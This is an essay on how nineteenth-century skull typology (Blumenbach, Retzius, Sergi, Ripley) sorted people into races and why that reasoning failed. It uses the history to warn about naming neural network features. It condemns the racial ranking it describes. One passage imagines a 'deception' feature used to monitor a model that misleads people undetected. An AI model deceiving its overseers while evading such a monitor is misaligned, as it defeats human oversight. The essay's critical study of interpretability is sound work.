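# Skull typology and neural network features: how sorting by internal form went wrong, and what it warns against in AI interpretability

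## Skull measurement, neural network features and the step from form to kind

Skull typology was the practice of sorting people into races by the shape of their heads. Anatomists began comparing skulls for this purpose in the late eighteenth century. They had a standard number for head shape by the 1840s, and by 1900 they were using it to draw racial maps of Europe. The practice lost its standing in mainstream science around the middle of the twentieth century. Interpretability is a much younger field, whose researchers study artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots. They try to work out how the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer relate to that answer. Like the anatomists, they find recurring patterns and name them.

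Skull typology and neural network interpretability share a step in reasoning, which is to infer a hidden kind from a recurring form. They have little else in common, and comparing them doesn't imply that they are morally alike. The inference failed for skulls, for reasons that historians and anthropologists have documented fairly well. Nobody yet knows how often it holds for neural networks, but researchers can test it, and some have.

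### Comparing skulls before 1890

Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, a physician at Göttingen, compared skulls by eye. According to Sommer's *Esthetics, Diagrammatics, and Metrics* (2024), he removed the lower jaws, set the skulls in a row on a table so that they rested on their cheekbones, and looked down at them from behind. He called this view the norma verticalis. The Dutch anatomist Petrus Camper instead used the facial angle, which measures how steeply the face slopes from forehead to jaw. Blumenbach objected that very different skulls could share a facial angle while similar skulls differed in it. From above, he could see most of the important proportions at a glance. His illustration of the method shows the skull of a Georgian woman between those of a woman from Guinea and an Evenki man from Siberia. In the 1795 edition of his book on human variety, he distinguished five varieties of humankind,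 based largely on his skull collection.

Blumenbach held that the five varieties shade into one another by imperceptible degrees and that no trait belongs to one of them alone. He therefore considered any division somewhat arbitrary, though he thought his own truer to nature than the others. Many English readers knew him through Thomas Bendyshe's 1865 translation, which, according to Sommer, presented the varieties as distinct and unequal races. Michael checked that translation against the original texts and found a pattern of errors in it. Anatomists lost Blumenbach's caution but kept using his method of viewing skulls from above throughout the nineteenth century. Turnbull (2020), in *Thinking About Craniometry*, reports that some of them preferred it because they doubted that anyone could measure the curves of a skull accurately. In the 1890s Sergi, professor of anthropology in Rome, was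 still sorting skulls by form, with a long list of new names.

Anders Retzius, a Swedish anatomist, measured the head shape that Blumenbach had judged by eye. The *Historical Bibliography* of medicine dates his method to an 1842 paper on the skulls of northern peoples. His measure, the cephalic index, is the greatest breadth of the head divided by its greatest length, times 100. A head as broad as it is long scores 100, and longer, narrower heads score lower. Flower's (1907) *Catalogue of the Specimens Illustrating the Osteology and Dentition of Vertebrated Animals*, which covers the collection of the Royal College of Surgeons in London, lists a skull from Majambo Bay in Madagascar that is 141 millimetres broad and 186 long, giving an index of 75.8.

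The usual cut-offs, which are also Flower's, fall at 75 and 80. The catalogue has only three skulls from Madagascar, and they happen to land in three different classes:

| Class | Technical term | Index | Skull from Madagascar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-headed | dolichocephalic | below 75 | 133 mm by 180 mm: 73.9 |
| Medium | mesaticephalic | 75 to 80 | 141 mm by 186 mm: 75.8 |
| Broad-headed | brachycephalic | above 80 | 139 mm by 169 mm: 82.2 |

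Three skulls prove nothing about Madagascar, of course. They do show how little it takes to scatter one island's people over the whole scheme.

The history of these classes is less tidy than the table. Retzius had only two, long and short. Biehler-Gomez and Porro (2025), in *Measuring minorities*, put his dividing line at 75, whereas Ramström, in *Anthropological and Race-biological Researches in Sweden*, an admiring account by an Uppsala professor, gives 75 as the average of his long heads and 83.7 as the average of his short ones. Both can hardly be right. The Penn Museum's history of skull study also credits Retzius with the medium class, but the anatomist William Turner took the term for it from the French anthropologist Paul Broca when he reported on the skulls from a British naval expedition (Turner (1884), in *The Voyage of H.M.S. Challenger*). Broca himself used five classes, with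 further lines at 77.8 and 83.3. Since competent anatomists could choose between two, three and five classes, the boundaries probably reflected their choices more than differences in the skulls. Flower acknowledged this, calling the divisions "artificial" but useful as an aid to memory, and he centred the medium band on an assumed average for the whole species.

Anatomists also measured skull length from different points. Flower started just above the bony prominence between the eyebrows. Turner started from the prominence itself, because observers did not always agree on where Flower's point lay. Turner found that in many skulls the choice made a difference of no more than two or three millimetres. Three extra millimetres of length would lower the cephalic index of the skull from Majambo Bay from 75.8 to 74.6 and change its class from medium to long. Flower also found by experiment that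 a skull's circumference could vary by as much as five millimetres between dry and wet.

None of this stopped people from using the index, which was quick and cheap to measure and worked on the living as well as the dead. The Italian army doctor Ridolfo Livi used the health records of 299,355 soldiers, including head measurements, for a study published between 1896 and 1905 (Biehler-Gomez and Porro). Researchers summarized such large samples as averages, which changed how people thought about the groups. Sommer (2024), in *Codifying a Diagrammatics of ‘Race’*, argues that instruments and averages began to "freeze" the gradations that Camper and Blumenbach had wanted to display. Tables with one figure for each race replaced rows of skulls that shaded into one another.

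A group's average index can hide wide variation among its skulls. The European skulls in Flower's catalogue have an average index of 78.7, which classes Europeans as a group as medium-headed. Yet only 39.4 per cent of the individual skulls are medium, while 43.7 per cent are broad and 16.9 per cent are long. Flower sensibly concluded that no form of skull, as the index measures it, is characteristic of Europeans in general.

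He also explained how he would read such a spread in any group. If the members differ widely, one will suspect that the group is the product of crossing between peoples who once differed in the trait, "or at all events" that the trait is of little importance. If they cluster closely around the average, one may assume that the group is purer and treat the trait as a distinctive mark of it. The percentages alone cannot show whether a wide spread means that pure types existed and later mixed, or that the trait was never much of a guide to anything.

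Skull typology is easy to confuse with phrenology, which the German physician Franz Joseph Gall founded in the late eighteenth century. Gall and his followers believed that the shape and size of the brain show on the outside of the skull, so that an examiner could read a person's character and intelligence from its bumps. Typologists instead measured individuals to assign them to groups, and based any claims they made about character on the group. According to the Penn Museum, phrenology had largely faded from educated opinion by the 1850s, when the cephalic index was just getting started, but it left behind the idea that skull form goes with intelligence and race. Phrenology rested on a false theory of the brain, whereas a typologist could get every measurement right and still be wrong about what the measurements were evidence of.

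People also used racial typology to rank and exclude others. The Philadelphia physician Samuel George Morton ordered the races by average skull capacity and treated the result as a ranking of intelligence. Sommer notes that statesmen used the books of Morton's school to portray slavery as natural, and that long heads were considered more advanced than round ones. Racial craniology was later a major part of race science in Nazi Germany. These uses are reason enough to condemn it. The lesson for neural networks comes from its separate failure as a method, because a scheme can sort badly even when its users don't want to rank anyone.

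### Activations and features

A neural network is a very long calculation. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies and adds to produce new lists for the next. The multipliers are fixed after training, but the numbers each layer produces, called activations, change with the input. A large model has thousands of activations for each word at each layer. Nobody decided what any of them should stand for. Training adjusted the multipliers until the predictions were good, and any order in the activations is a by-product of that.

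A feature is a property of the input that a network is thought to represent internally, such as the text being in French, a name belonging to a city, or a line of code containing a mistake. The usual evidence is a number calculated from the activations that is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. Sometimes this number is a single activation, but more often it is a weighted sum of many. Such a sum is somewhat like the cephalic index, which also reduces several measurements to one number. In both cases, one can ask whether the number corresponds to something in the object or is only a convenient way of describing it.

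The words "is held to" matter in that definition because researchers sometimes use "feature" for both an observation, such as that a number goes up on French text, and a hypothesis, such as that the network represents French and uses that fact to choose its next word. In much recent work, researchers find the sums automatically with sparse autoencoders (second networks trained to rebuild the activations from a few active units at a time). A person or another model then writes a short label for each unit, and later readers may see only those two or three words.

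### Four steps from a form to a kind

The reasoning that took anthropologists from calipers to races has four steps, and each has a counterpart in the study of networks.

1. A form recurs. Many skulls in a region turn out long; the same pattern of activations turns up on many texts.
2. Someone names the form: "dolichocephalic", or "French text".
3. People take the named form to be stable and deep, and put the exceptions down to noise or mixture.
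4. From the name, they infer properties that nobody has observed.

Noticing that a form recurs does no harm, provided the measuring is honest and a second observer gets much the same result. Naming the form is also harmless, and hard to avoid. The only danger is that people remember the name more easily than the cut-off behind it. In a 1912 passage that Biehler-Gomez and Porro quote, the anthropologist Franz Boas still felt the need to point out that calling heads with an index of 80 or more brachycephalic was "a mere convenience of description" and did not make them a biological type. By then he had stopped using the terms himself because readers kept misunderstanding them.

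At the third step, a form becomes a type, meaning a form treated as a real kind, of which individuals are more or less perfect examples. This step needs evidence both that the form is stable and that it is deep. A stable form persists when conditions change. The hereditary theory of head form, as Biehler-Gomez and Porro summarise it, was that each race had kept its form since very remote times, that children inherited it, and that it was settled by about the age of two. One can check all of that by measuring parents and children, or the same people under different conditions of life. The corresponding checks for a network are to repeat the analysis from a different random start, to try the pattern on unfamiliar kinds of text, and to look again after further training. A typologist who called a form deep credited its bearers with an essence, an underlying nature that they all share and that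 explains their other properties. The more modest equivalent for a network is that it uses the pattern to produce its output, which checks of stability don't establish, because a pattern could be stable without being used.

Anyone who accepts only the first of Flower's two explanations, and reads every wide spread as a sign of mixture, makes his types very hard to refute, because a narrow spread then shows a pure race and a wide one shows a blend of several pure races. A researcher can explain away exceptions in a network the same way. Suppose that a pattern labelled "French text" is also active on some recipes in English. This could be noise, or the pattern could track something else, perhaps a food vocabulary that French texts happen to share, in which case the label was wrong from the beginning. Calling it noise is legitimate only after somebody has looked into the recipes.

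The fourth step made types attractive, since a name that predicts nothing is of little use. A chemist who identifies a piece of metal as gold can correctly state its melting point without heating it, because other people have melted a good deal of gold and found that the properties go together. The inference is only as reliable as that record. People drew similar inferences from skull types without a record like this. The Penn Museum cites a 1918 *Washington Post* article that attributed German brutality in the war to the spread of round-headed "savage" Prussians at the expense of "gentle" long-headed Teutons. No head measurement shows gentleness, which people had attached to the name of the type.

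This step could have practical consequences in work on neural networks. Suppose researchers find a pattern that is active on passages about lying, label it "deception", and later use it to monitor a model. The pattern is inactive while the model answers a question, so they conclude that the answer is honest. But their evidence so far concerns only texts about lying. To find out whether the pattern is also active when the model itself misleads someone, they would have to check the activations during several kinds of known deception by the model.

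## Sergi's sixteen skull forms, 1893 to 1901

Giuseppe Sergi based claims about the history of peoples on recurring skull forms, though he thought little of the cephalic index. He had studied comparative anatomy and Indo-European philology before he took the chair of anthropology in Rome in 1884, and he wanted to classify people as a zoologist classifies animals. In *The Varieties of the Human Species*, he argued that a practised observer could tell from the shape of skulls which ancient stocks made up a population. The Italian original appeared in 1893, and the Smithsonian Institution published the translation a year later.

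### Mixed peoples and persistent skulls

Much of Sergi's case was reasonable. Every people he knew of was a mixture, so a classifier needed a trait that survives mixing. Skin colour, the usual choice, has many gradations within each supposed colour group, and descendants easily gain or lose it through intermarriage. The French naturalist Armand de Quatrefages had put the Abyssinians in the white race despite their dark skin, because he thought their skeletons belonged there. Sergi fairly objected that this was no longer classifying by colour. He found stature too crude because it is only a single length, and the face too variable because it has many small bones covered by active muscles. He therefore chose the braincase. He believed that the brain moulds the skull, so that sorting skulls also meant sorting brains, but he admitted that nobody knew which mental traits went with which form.

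Sergi also held that when peoples mix, their traits combine in one person without blending, which he called "syncretism". Someone might have the skull of one ancestral stock, the face of another and the colouring of a third, each of them intact. He thought two pure types that married only each other for several generations might produce a stable hybrid, as animals and plants do, but that among humans a third stock always arrives first.

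The best evidence for syncretism came from Franz Boas, who had measured people of mixed Native American and European descent. Sergi (1900) reports in *Specie e varietà umane* that the breadth of their faces tended towards one parental type or the other rather than the middle. But Boas also found intermediate noses, and he wrote that intermediate heads and faces occur, but less often than the parental forms. Sergi dismissed these as swings between the two parental types, which meant that no child's face could count as a blend.

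His attack on averages is the best part of the book. The anthropologist Emil Schmidt had found that the average skull capacity of Egyptian men rose from 1,394 cubic centimetres in antiquity to 1,421 in more recent times, while that of women fell from 1,257 to 1,206. Sergi suggested that the mixture of skull varieties had changed. It would be odd if men's brains had grown while women's shrank. Two of the capacities he assigned to Egyptian varieties were 1,260 and 1,550. If a cemetery holds equal numbers of each, the average is 1,405. If three quarters of the skulls belong to the larger variety, the average is about 1,478, though neither variety has changed. He used the same reasoning against the popular belief that civilization had enlarged the brain. Broca's modern Parisian men averaged 28 cubic centimetres more than his twelfth-century ones, but prehistoric men from Lozère, in southern France,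 had averaged more than either.

The argument works only if the population consists of distinct varieties. Men's skulls range from about 1,000 to 2,000 cubic centimetres in capacity, and Sergi considered this too wide for individual variation. He wrote that if this range counted as individual variation, the difference between a cat and a tiger could too. But he had no independent estimate of how much the members of one variety can differ, so he was relying on this comparison.

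Sergi himself said that his whole method depended on the persistence of skull forms. In Neolithic graves in Sicily he had found two forms that he also recognized in modern Sicilian skulls, and he reported that their capacities had not changed either. He presented one as a small variety and the other as a large one, but his figures for the small variety (1,230 to 1,405 cubic centimetres) are for women, and those for the large one (1,470 to 1,564) are for men. In Broca's modern Parisian series, men's skull capacity exceeds women's by 222 cubic centimetres on average. The difference between Sergi's two varieties could therefore be mostly or entirely a difference between the sexes.

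In 1900 Sergi added pictures of four skulls with an elliptical outline and a wedge-shaped back. One came from prehistoric Switzerland, one from an Italian cemetery begun in the eighth century BC, one from an ancient Russian burial mound and one from modern Ghinda, in what he called Abyssinia. He thought so close a match could not be accidental, but he had thousands of skulls to choose from, and anyone looking for a match among that many will probably find one.

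The criminologist Cesare Lombroso believed that climate, food and way of life remake newcomers until they resemble the natives. Sergi answered with skulls from Rome. Foreign forms were already present when the city was founded, had become more common by the end of the republic, and were more common still among 400 skulls from burials about a century old. If Rome remade its immigrants, these forms should have become rarer. This is a good argument against Lombroso's claim. But Sergi identified the foreigners by their skulls, so if the heads of native Romans had changed shape, he would have recorded the change as immigration. Anthropologists later avoided this problem by measuring immigrants and their children.

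### One index, many outlines

Sergi criticised the cephalic index on geometric grounds, because skulls with different outlines can have the same index. A skull 190 millimetres long and 143 wide has an index of about 75 wherever its widest point lies. If that point is near the middle, the outline from above may be an ellipse. If it lies further back, the outline is more like an egg, and if it lies very far back, a wedge. Sergi showed this with a lettered diagram, in which he moved a line of constant breadth back along the length of the skull and got a different curve at each position, all with the same index.

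The classes did not separate peoples either, because every population has a mix of long, medium and broad heads. When the German anatomist Hermann Welcker arranged peoples by their index, the Romans ended up beside Australians and Africans. Rudolf Virchow, the most eminent German anthropologist of the day, agreed with Sergi at a congress in Moscow that broad skulls with the same index can be quite different kinds.

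Sergi also saw that the index classes divided a continuum. Some anthropologists took medium heads for a separate race, others for a cross between long and broad heads. He replied that a skull with an index of 76 is hardly less long than one with an index of 75, and that medium heads are common in parts of Abyssinia and Somalia where there are no broad heads to cross with. He concluded that medium heads continue the long ones and that only convention divides them, but he did not apply this reasoning to his own forms. By his description, an ovoid differs little from a typical ellipsoid except for a swelling at the sides, and nothing in his account rules out every degree of swelling in between. He had shown that one number loses most of a skull's shape, but this doesn't imply that skull shapes fall into distinct kinds.

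### Sorting by eye

Sergi found the forms by lining up skulls on a table, as Blumenbach had. He preferred unsawn skulls of one colour, since stains and saw cuts can mislead the eye. He compared them from every side, grouped those that looked alike, and then went through each group again to split off subgroups. He chose one typical skull from each group, drew its outline at a third or half of its real size, and named the form, usually from Greek. He kept track of sex, left out obviously diseased skulls and normally used only adults. He wrote that, with enough practice, one can classify a skull of a common form without comparing it to others.

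Sergi usually began by looking at the skull from above, as Blumenbach had. He sorted more than 3,500 skulls, most of them from the Mediterranean, Russia and Melanesia, into sixteen varieties. Johannes Ranke, a German anthropologist who liked the method, had already urged him to settle on a limited number of primary forms, and by 1900 Sergi had reduced the list to nine.

| Variety in 1893 | What the skull looks like | In the list of 1900 |
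|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | ellipse from above | kept |
| Pentagonoid | five-sided, with pointed sides | kept |
| Rhomboid | lozenge with a narrow forehead | kept |
| Ovoid | egg | kept |
| Sphenoid | wedge, widest far back | kept, with some skulls moved to a new variety, the beloid (arrowhead) |
| Spheroid | rounded all over | kept |
| Byrsoid | purse | now a kind of ovoid |
| Parallelepipedoid | box with parallel sides | now a kind of ellipsoid |
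| Cylindroid | long and rounded all round | now a kind of ellipsoid |
| Cuboid | cube | kept |
| Trapezoid | sloping front and back, seen from the side | absent |
| Acmonoid | anvil | now a kind of pentagonoid |
| Lophocephalic | ridge along the top | now a kind of ovoid |
| Chomatocephalic | mound | absent |
| Platycephalic | flat top | kept |
| Skopeloid | rock with its summit at the back | absent |

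Sergi divided the varieties into subvarieties, which he wrote as A + a, A + b and so on. The capital letter stands for the main form and the small letter for a further trait that also recurs. *Ellipsoides embolicus*, for example, is an ellipsoid whose back juts out like the prow of a ship. A Greek letter marked a third level, as in A + a + α. He counted 22 subvarieties of Platycephalus alone, several of them with subgroups. He also sorted skulls by size, which further multiplied the number of categories. The sizes ranged from *micros*, up to about 1,150 cubic centimetres, to *maximus*, above 1,700.

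Sergi had a good deal of freedom in classifying skulls, because no rule fixed which view mattered most. If the side, back or front of a skull showed something more striking than the view from above, he classified by that. A flat-topped skull with an egg-shaped outline could be a flat-top or an ovoid. Sergi classified one of the two Sicilian forms he had used to demonstrate persistence as a flat-top in 1893. In 1900 he classified the same skulls as ovoids, because he had decided that their outline mattered more.

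In 1899 the anatomist Gustav Schwalbe criticized Sergi's method in a study of the "Java man" fossils. By Sergi's account, Schwalbe objected that the varieties followed no single rule, and that the choice between "ellipsoid" and "ovoid" was up to the observer. Schwalbe had also measured the skulls in Sergi's illustrations and found that the greatest breadth was not where the descriptions put it. Sergi partly accepted the first objection and said he had corrected the fault. He answered the second by saying that we see the shape of a skull directly, as we see that a figure is a triangle. He blamed the mismatch in the illustrations on photography, which he said very often makes a sharp pentagonoid look like a true ovoid.

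These answers don't help him much. A triangle has exactly three sides, whereas a skull only roughly resembles an ellipse or an egg. And if a change of camera angle can turn a pentagonoid into an ovoid, the two forms must be very similar.

Sergi invited doubters to his laboratory to learn the forms or see them for themselves. He did not make the obvious check of having two trained people sort the same skulls separately and comparing the results. He was also encouraged by the work of J. Aitken Meigs, a Philadelphia anthropologist who in 1866 had sorted Native American skulls into wedge-shaped, flat, globular, cubic and other forms. Sergi had not known of this work when he devised his own scheme, and he took the agreement as a sign that the forms were real. The agreement is some evidence for that, but the two men had sorted different collections, both used ordinary geometric terms for rounded,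 boxlike objects, and Sergi conceded that the same name might not always cover the same form.

### A test that a collection without types would pass

Sergi used repetition to tell types from individual variations. He wrote that individual variations "are not repeated", or repeat only by accident, while types recur in groups. However, even a collection with no types would pass this test.

Suppose 3,500 skulls differ in three traits: how far back the widest point lies, how high the vault is, and how much the back of the head projects. Each trait varies smoothly, without gaps or clusters, and independently of the other two. If an anthropologist divides each trait into three equally common grades, say low, middle and high, he gets 27 combinations, each containing 130 skulls, give or take a dozen or so. Every combination "repeats" many times. He could draw a typical skull for each and give it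 a Greek name, but all 27 types would be products of where he made the cuts.

Subvarieties pass just as easily. A fourth trait cut the same way gives 81 combinations with about 43 skulls each, and a fifth gives 243 with about 14. The number of types then depends on how many traits the collector examines and how many skulls he owns. The traits of real skulls are not independent, so some combinations would be common and others rare. Sergi reported a pattern like this, calling ellipsoids very common and cylindroids rather rare, but it would appear even if skulls did not fall into types.

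The example also weakens the argument from persistence. If the heads of a region vary over about the same range, all 27 combinations will reappear in the graves of every century. Sergi's matches between Neolithic and modern skulls were some evidence that the range had not moved very far, but not that it consisted of separate types handed down unchanged.

Gaps between forms would have been better evidence of separate kinds than repetition. If ellipsoids and ovoids are separate kinds, skulls halfway between them should be scarcer than clear examples of either. Testing this requires counts, but *The Varieties of the Human Species* gives no figures for how many skulls belonged to each variety or how many were hard to place. Sergi's procedure also tended to hide the doubtful skulls. In his 1892 work on Melanesian skulls, he practiced typology in the strict sense, first picking out the most characteristic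 examples of each form and then adding skulls in which the same traits were weaker or masked by others.

Sergi did not always keep to the rule himself. *Ovoides longissimus*, a subvariety from 1900, seems to rest on a single skull, 202 millimetres long, that had recently reached his museum. He allowed that more varieties might turn up around the Mediterranean, but expected them to be few and "probably brought from other localities". He could therefore explain an unfamiliar skull as one that came from elsewhere and leave his list of local types unchanged.

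To find out how much a single species can vary, Schwalbe measured about 200 otter skulls from Alsace. Their breadth index ran from 74 to 87. In Sergi's pictures of human types, the position of the greatest breadth varied by 14.3 units, or by 8.2 without the most extreme wedge. Schwalbe concluded that all the human forms were individual variations within one species, although the two indices don't appear to measure the same thing and so are only loosely comparable. Sergi replied that indices cannot be used to recognize types, so they cannot show that there are none, and that Schwalbe had assumed from the start that the skulls all belonged to one type. That complaint is fair, but Sergi had assumed the opposite, and Schwalbe had at least tried to measure ordinary variation in an animal that nobody wanted to divide into races.

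Sergi noted that rhomboid skulls are often found in infants and called this "a fact worthy of attention", but then went on to the ovoid. Elsewhere in the same book he warns that the forms of infants' skulls are neither definite nor permanent. Perhaps some rhomboid adults had kept more of their childhood head proportions. If so, the form would reflect how a head had grown and would not indicate ancestral stock.

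### The Mediterranean race

Sergi had always meant to use the forms to trace where each stock came from and which way it had travelled, once anthropologists had mapped them. In 1895 he published a book on the origin and spread of the Mediterranean stock, which became known in English as *The Mediterranean Race* (1901). By 1900 he recognized two human species in the regions he had studied, the Eurafrican and the Eurasian. He divided the Eurafrican species into three races, the African, the Mediterranean and the Nordic, which differed in colour from brown-black through brown to blond, but he considered their skulls and faces to be of one type.

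Sergi traced the Eurafricans to Africa. He believed that one branch had settled around the Mediterranean and created the civilizations of Egypt, Greece and Rome, while another had moved north and become pale. He considered the Aryans, whom many northern writers credited with those civilizations, to be later invaders and barbarians. This put him at odds with those who placed blond northerners at the top of humanity, and W. E. B. Du Bois and other African-American writers later used the idea of a Mediterranean race with African members to argue against claims of racial purity. But Sergi still ranked races, calling the Mediterranean race the greatest in the world, and in 1893 he had described Melanesian peoples as inferior.

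Some Italian scholars criticized Sergi's method. By Sergi's account, Paolo Mantegazza, who led the Florentine school of anthropology, answered it with some twenty lines of ridicule, and Ettore Regalia wrote 64 pages on the faults in measurements that Sergi had invented and soon dropped. The zoologist Enrico Giglioli objected that Sergi's forms put Melanesians together with Australians, whom anthropologists had good reasons to keep apart. Sergi had found it absurd when Welcker's index put Romans beside Australians, yet he grouped the skulls of a prehistoric Swiss and a modern inhabitant of Ghinda as wedge-backed ellipsoids and took the match as proof that the type persists.

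Sergi's distinction between his two species also relied on something very like the cephalic index. In 1900 he moved the Egyptian skulls from the wedge-shaped variety to a new one, the beloid, because he held that the other wedge-shaped skulls belonged to a different human species and were much broader and shorter. The first reason is circular, because he used a conclusion about descent to sort the forms that were supposed to establish descent. The second is in effect the cephalic index. To illustrate how far apart the two species were, he chose a long-headed Mediterranean and a broad-headed Bavarian, a pair that William Z. Ripley could have told apart with the index he relied on.

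Syncretism, Sergi's belief that skull form, face, stature and colour are inherited separately and recombine freely, made the historical claims even harder to defend. If he was right, a skull form may be a good tracer of one strand of ancestry, but it is a poor guide to anything else about its owner. A Neolithic Sicilian and a modern one might share an ellipsoid skull and nothing more. In 1893 Sergi only hoped that anthropologists would some day find psychological traits that go with the predominant types in a population, and said that nobody had yet done so. Eight years later, he was telling English readers that people with a particular type of skull had built the pyramids and the Parthenon.

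## Ripley's three European races and Deniker's ten, 1897 to 1900

William Z. Ripley relied on the cephalic index, which Sergi had rejected, and combined it with maps of colouring and height. He taught sociology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and anthropology at Columbia University, and he measured few people himself. In *The Races of Europe*, a reprint of his 1899 book, Ripley (1915) claimed little originality and described the work as an effort to put other people's measurements in order. He wrote that his wife, who drew many of the maps, had done enough for both their names to be on the title page, but only his appears there.

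Most of the measurements came from army recruits and schoolchildren. For hair and eye colour, Ripley counted observations of about 10.2 million children and 1.6 million adults. Head measurements were harder to get. In Ireland, the British anthropologist John Beddoe had two companions pretend to argue about the size and shape of their heads, settled the dispute with his calipers, and then measured the bystanders, who had begun betting on their own heads.

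### From three maps to three races

Ripley first mapped each trait by itself. Some communes in the high Alps of north-western Italy had an average cephalic index of 89, while some in Corsica, less than 300 miles away, averaged 73. Between such extremes the averages changed gradually, which persuaded him that the pattern was no accident. Broad heads prevailed in the Alps and the middle of the continent, with long heads to the north and south. The maps of colouring and height then divided the long-headed peoples in two, because the northerners tended to be tall and fair and the southerners shorter and dark. He concluded that Europe had three races:

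| Race | Head | Face | Hair | Eyes | Height | Nose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teutonic | long | long | very light | blue | tall | narrow, aquiline |
| Alpine | round | broad | light chestnut | hazel-grey | medium, stocky | variable, rather broad |
| Mediterranean | long | long | dark brown or black | dark | medium, slender | rather broad |

Ripley ranked head form first as a test of race, colouring second and height last. Food, work and city life affect height, and the poorer classes of Glasgow and Edinburgh were on average four inches shorter than people in the suburban districts. Mountain people were often fairer than he expected from their race, and he put this down to climate or poverty. He argued that nobody chooses a partner by the shape of the skull, because people hardly notice small differences in it, and hair and headdresses hide them. Climate, food and habits of life also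 seemed to leave head form unchanged, and chance variation averages out in large samples.

The claim that living conditions do not change the shape of the head mattered most, but Ripley offered little evidence for it. Johannes Ranke had long argued that living in mountains has some natural connection with broad heads. Ripley replied that every attempt to trace this connection in detail had failed. He said he could cite volumes of evidence against it, but did not. His own map included some, since the mountain people of inland Corsica were among the longest-headed in Europe. But he was inconsistent about the effects of mountains. He attributed mountain people's broad heads to race, yet when they were unexpectedly fair, he attributed this to the mountains and treated colouring as a less reliable test of race.

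He also contradicted himself. He wrote that hard cradles modify the shape of the skull, naming Armenians and other peoples of Asia Minor as possible examples, and a page later he ruled out habits of life as an influence on that shape.

### Ammon's missing photograph

Ripley knew that mapping three traits separately was not enough to establish a race. He wrote that one must then show that the traits combine into types, and finally that the types are hereditary. The direct way to test whether the traits combine is to check whether, within one population, blonds are taller than brunets, or tall men longer-headed than short ones. In chapter VI he admitted that in most cases no constant association appears.

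Researchers had found that taller men were fairer in Scandinavia, Italy, most of the British Isles and several other places. In Bavaria, Baden and Poland, along the Adriatic, and among European recruits in the American Civil War, they had found either no association or the opposite one. The results for head form, which Ripley put in an appendix, supported his scheme no better. Long-headed men were taller in Norway and shorter in Italy, as the scheme required, but studies in Bavaria, Russia, France and Spain found no relation between head form and height. Most observers also found no relation between head form and colouring.

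Ripley blamed the failures on environment, racial mixture or chance. He expected the traits to go together most reliably at the edges of Europe, where peoples had mixed least. This seems backwards. If every Norwegian belonged to a single tall, blond, long-headed race, some would still be taller than others, but there would be no reason for the taller ones to be blonder. Traits go together in individuals when two peoples have recently come to live in one place, and the association fades as they intermarry. If tall Norwegians really were fairer than short ones, that would be a sign of mixture in Norway.

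Ripley wrote to Otto Ammon, an anthropologist in Karlsruhe, for photographs of a pure Alpine type from the Black Forest to use as illustrations. Ammon, who had measured thousands of heads in Baden, answered that he had not been able to find a perfect specimen. All his round-headed men were too fair, too tall, too narrow in the nose or, in Ripley's words, something else "that they ought not to be".

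A photograph of a man with all the Alpine traits would have proved very little, because such men could occur by chance. Ripley's table lists six traits. Suppose that each Alpine trait occurs in 30 per cent of men, independently of the others. About 0.07 per cent of men (0.3 to the sixth power) would then have all six. Among 6,800 men, the number of Baden recruits in one of Ammon's studies, that would be about five. To support the existence of an Alpine race, Ripley needed to show that the full combination occurred more often than it would by chance, and his chapter has no such count.

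Ammon's recruits do show a real association between hair and eye colour. Of the blue-eyed men, 63 per cent had light hair, and of the dark-eyed men, 84 per cent had brown or black hair. But both traits depend on pigment, so the association could easily arise without an ancestral race.

### Mountains, salts and vases

Ripley answered that his position did not require even one perfect specimen. He wrote that the perfect type "exists for us nevertheless". He borrowed a definition from the French anthropologist Paul Topinard, who had called race an abstract conception, "the rehabilitation of a real but directly unattainable thing". Ripley did not believe that his three races had ever existed in pure form. He thought that migration and mixture began to undo a race as soon as heredity and local conditions began to form it.

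Ripley compared his method to geology. A geologist reconstructs a mountain range from its worn-down roots, knowing that it never stood complete, because erosion began while the rock was still rising. Ripley was right that this is respectable science and that an idealization can be useful even if nothing ever matched it. But the geologist has good reasons for the shape he draws. The same layers, in the same order, slope up towards the eroded gap on one side and down from it on the other, and he knows how layers form and fold. If a borehole turned up the wrong rock, he would have to redraw the mountain. Ripley had no comparable knowledge of what holds traits together in a race. He even reported that in nine cases out of ten people inherit physical traits independently of one another, which suggests that the traits don't stay together.

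His other comparison was with chemical salts, which separate in water. He wrote that one can often show from the proportions of the elements in the liquid that they once formed a single compound, but this isn't always possible. A solution of sodium chloride and potassium nitrate is identical to one of potassium chloride and sodium nitrate in matching amounts. In the same way, a thoroughly mixed population that is half tall and half short, half fair and half dark, could descend from tall blonds and short brunets or from short blonds and tall brunets, because both would produce the same proportions of each trait.

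Ripley also compared himself to an archaeologist who completes a painted figure from fragments of different vases. If colouring was associated with height in one district, and height with head form in another, he felt entitled to combine all three. He acknowledged that this required an assumption, but it is a large one, because colouring can correlate with height, and height with head form, without colouring correlating with head form.

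### Sixty per cent blond, sixty per cent tall

Ripley himself warned against inferring types from maps. Suppose one observer finds that 60 per cent of 10,000 Hollanders are blond, and another finds that 60 per cent of the same people are tall. Tall blonds could still be a minority. The 4,000 people who are not blond could all be tall, in which case only 2,000 people, or 20 per cent, would be both. If the two traits are independent, 60 per cent of the 6,000 blonds will be tall, making 3,600 people, or 36 per cent, both tall and blond.

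| Relation between the traits | Tall and blond | Short and blond | Tall and dark | Short and dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least overlap possible | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Independent | 3,600 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Most overlap possible | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |

A map of blondness and a map of height would look the same in all three cases. Only a count of both traits in the same people can distinguish the cases, and Ripley noted that different observers had usually measured different people. He was reassured by the number of parallel studies, which he said all pointed in one direction, but his own list of places where tall men were no fairer than short ones contradicts this.

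Ripley also acknowledged how much populations overlap. He plotted the heights of Scots, of Ligurians from north-western Italy and of Sardinians. The most common height was about five feet nine and a half inches among the Scots, 1.65 metres (five feet five) among the Ligurians and 1.60 metres among the Sardinians. Yet about 5 per cent of the Scots were 1.70 metres tall, the same share as among the Ligurians, and a fair number of Sardinians reached that height too. Ripley concluded that calling the Scots a tall people means only that tall men are more common in Scotland than elsewhere, and he described most people as "merely neutral".

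Ripley had good reason to give up on types at this point, but he treated the neutral majority as an obstacle and tried to separate "the typical wheat from the non-committal straw". He also interpreted the curves much as Flower had interpreted the spread of an index. He took the narrow Sardinian curve as a sign of an isolated, uniform people, and the broad Scottish one as a sign of mixture, unequal conditions of life, or both.

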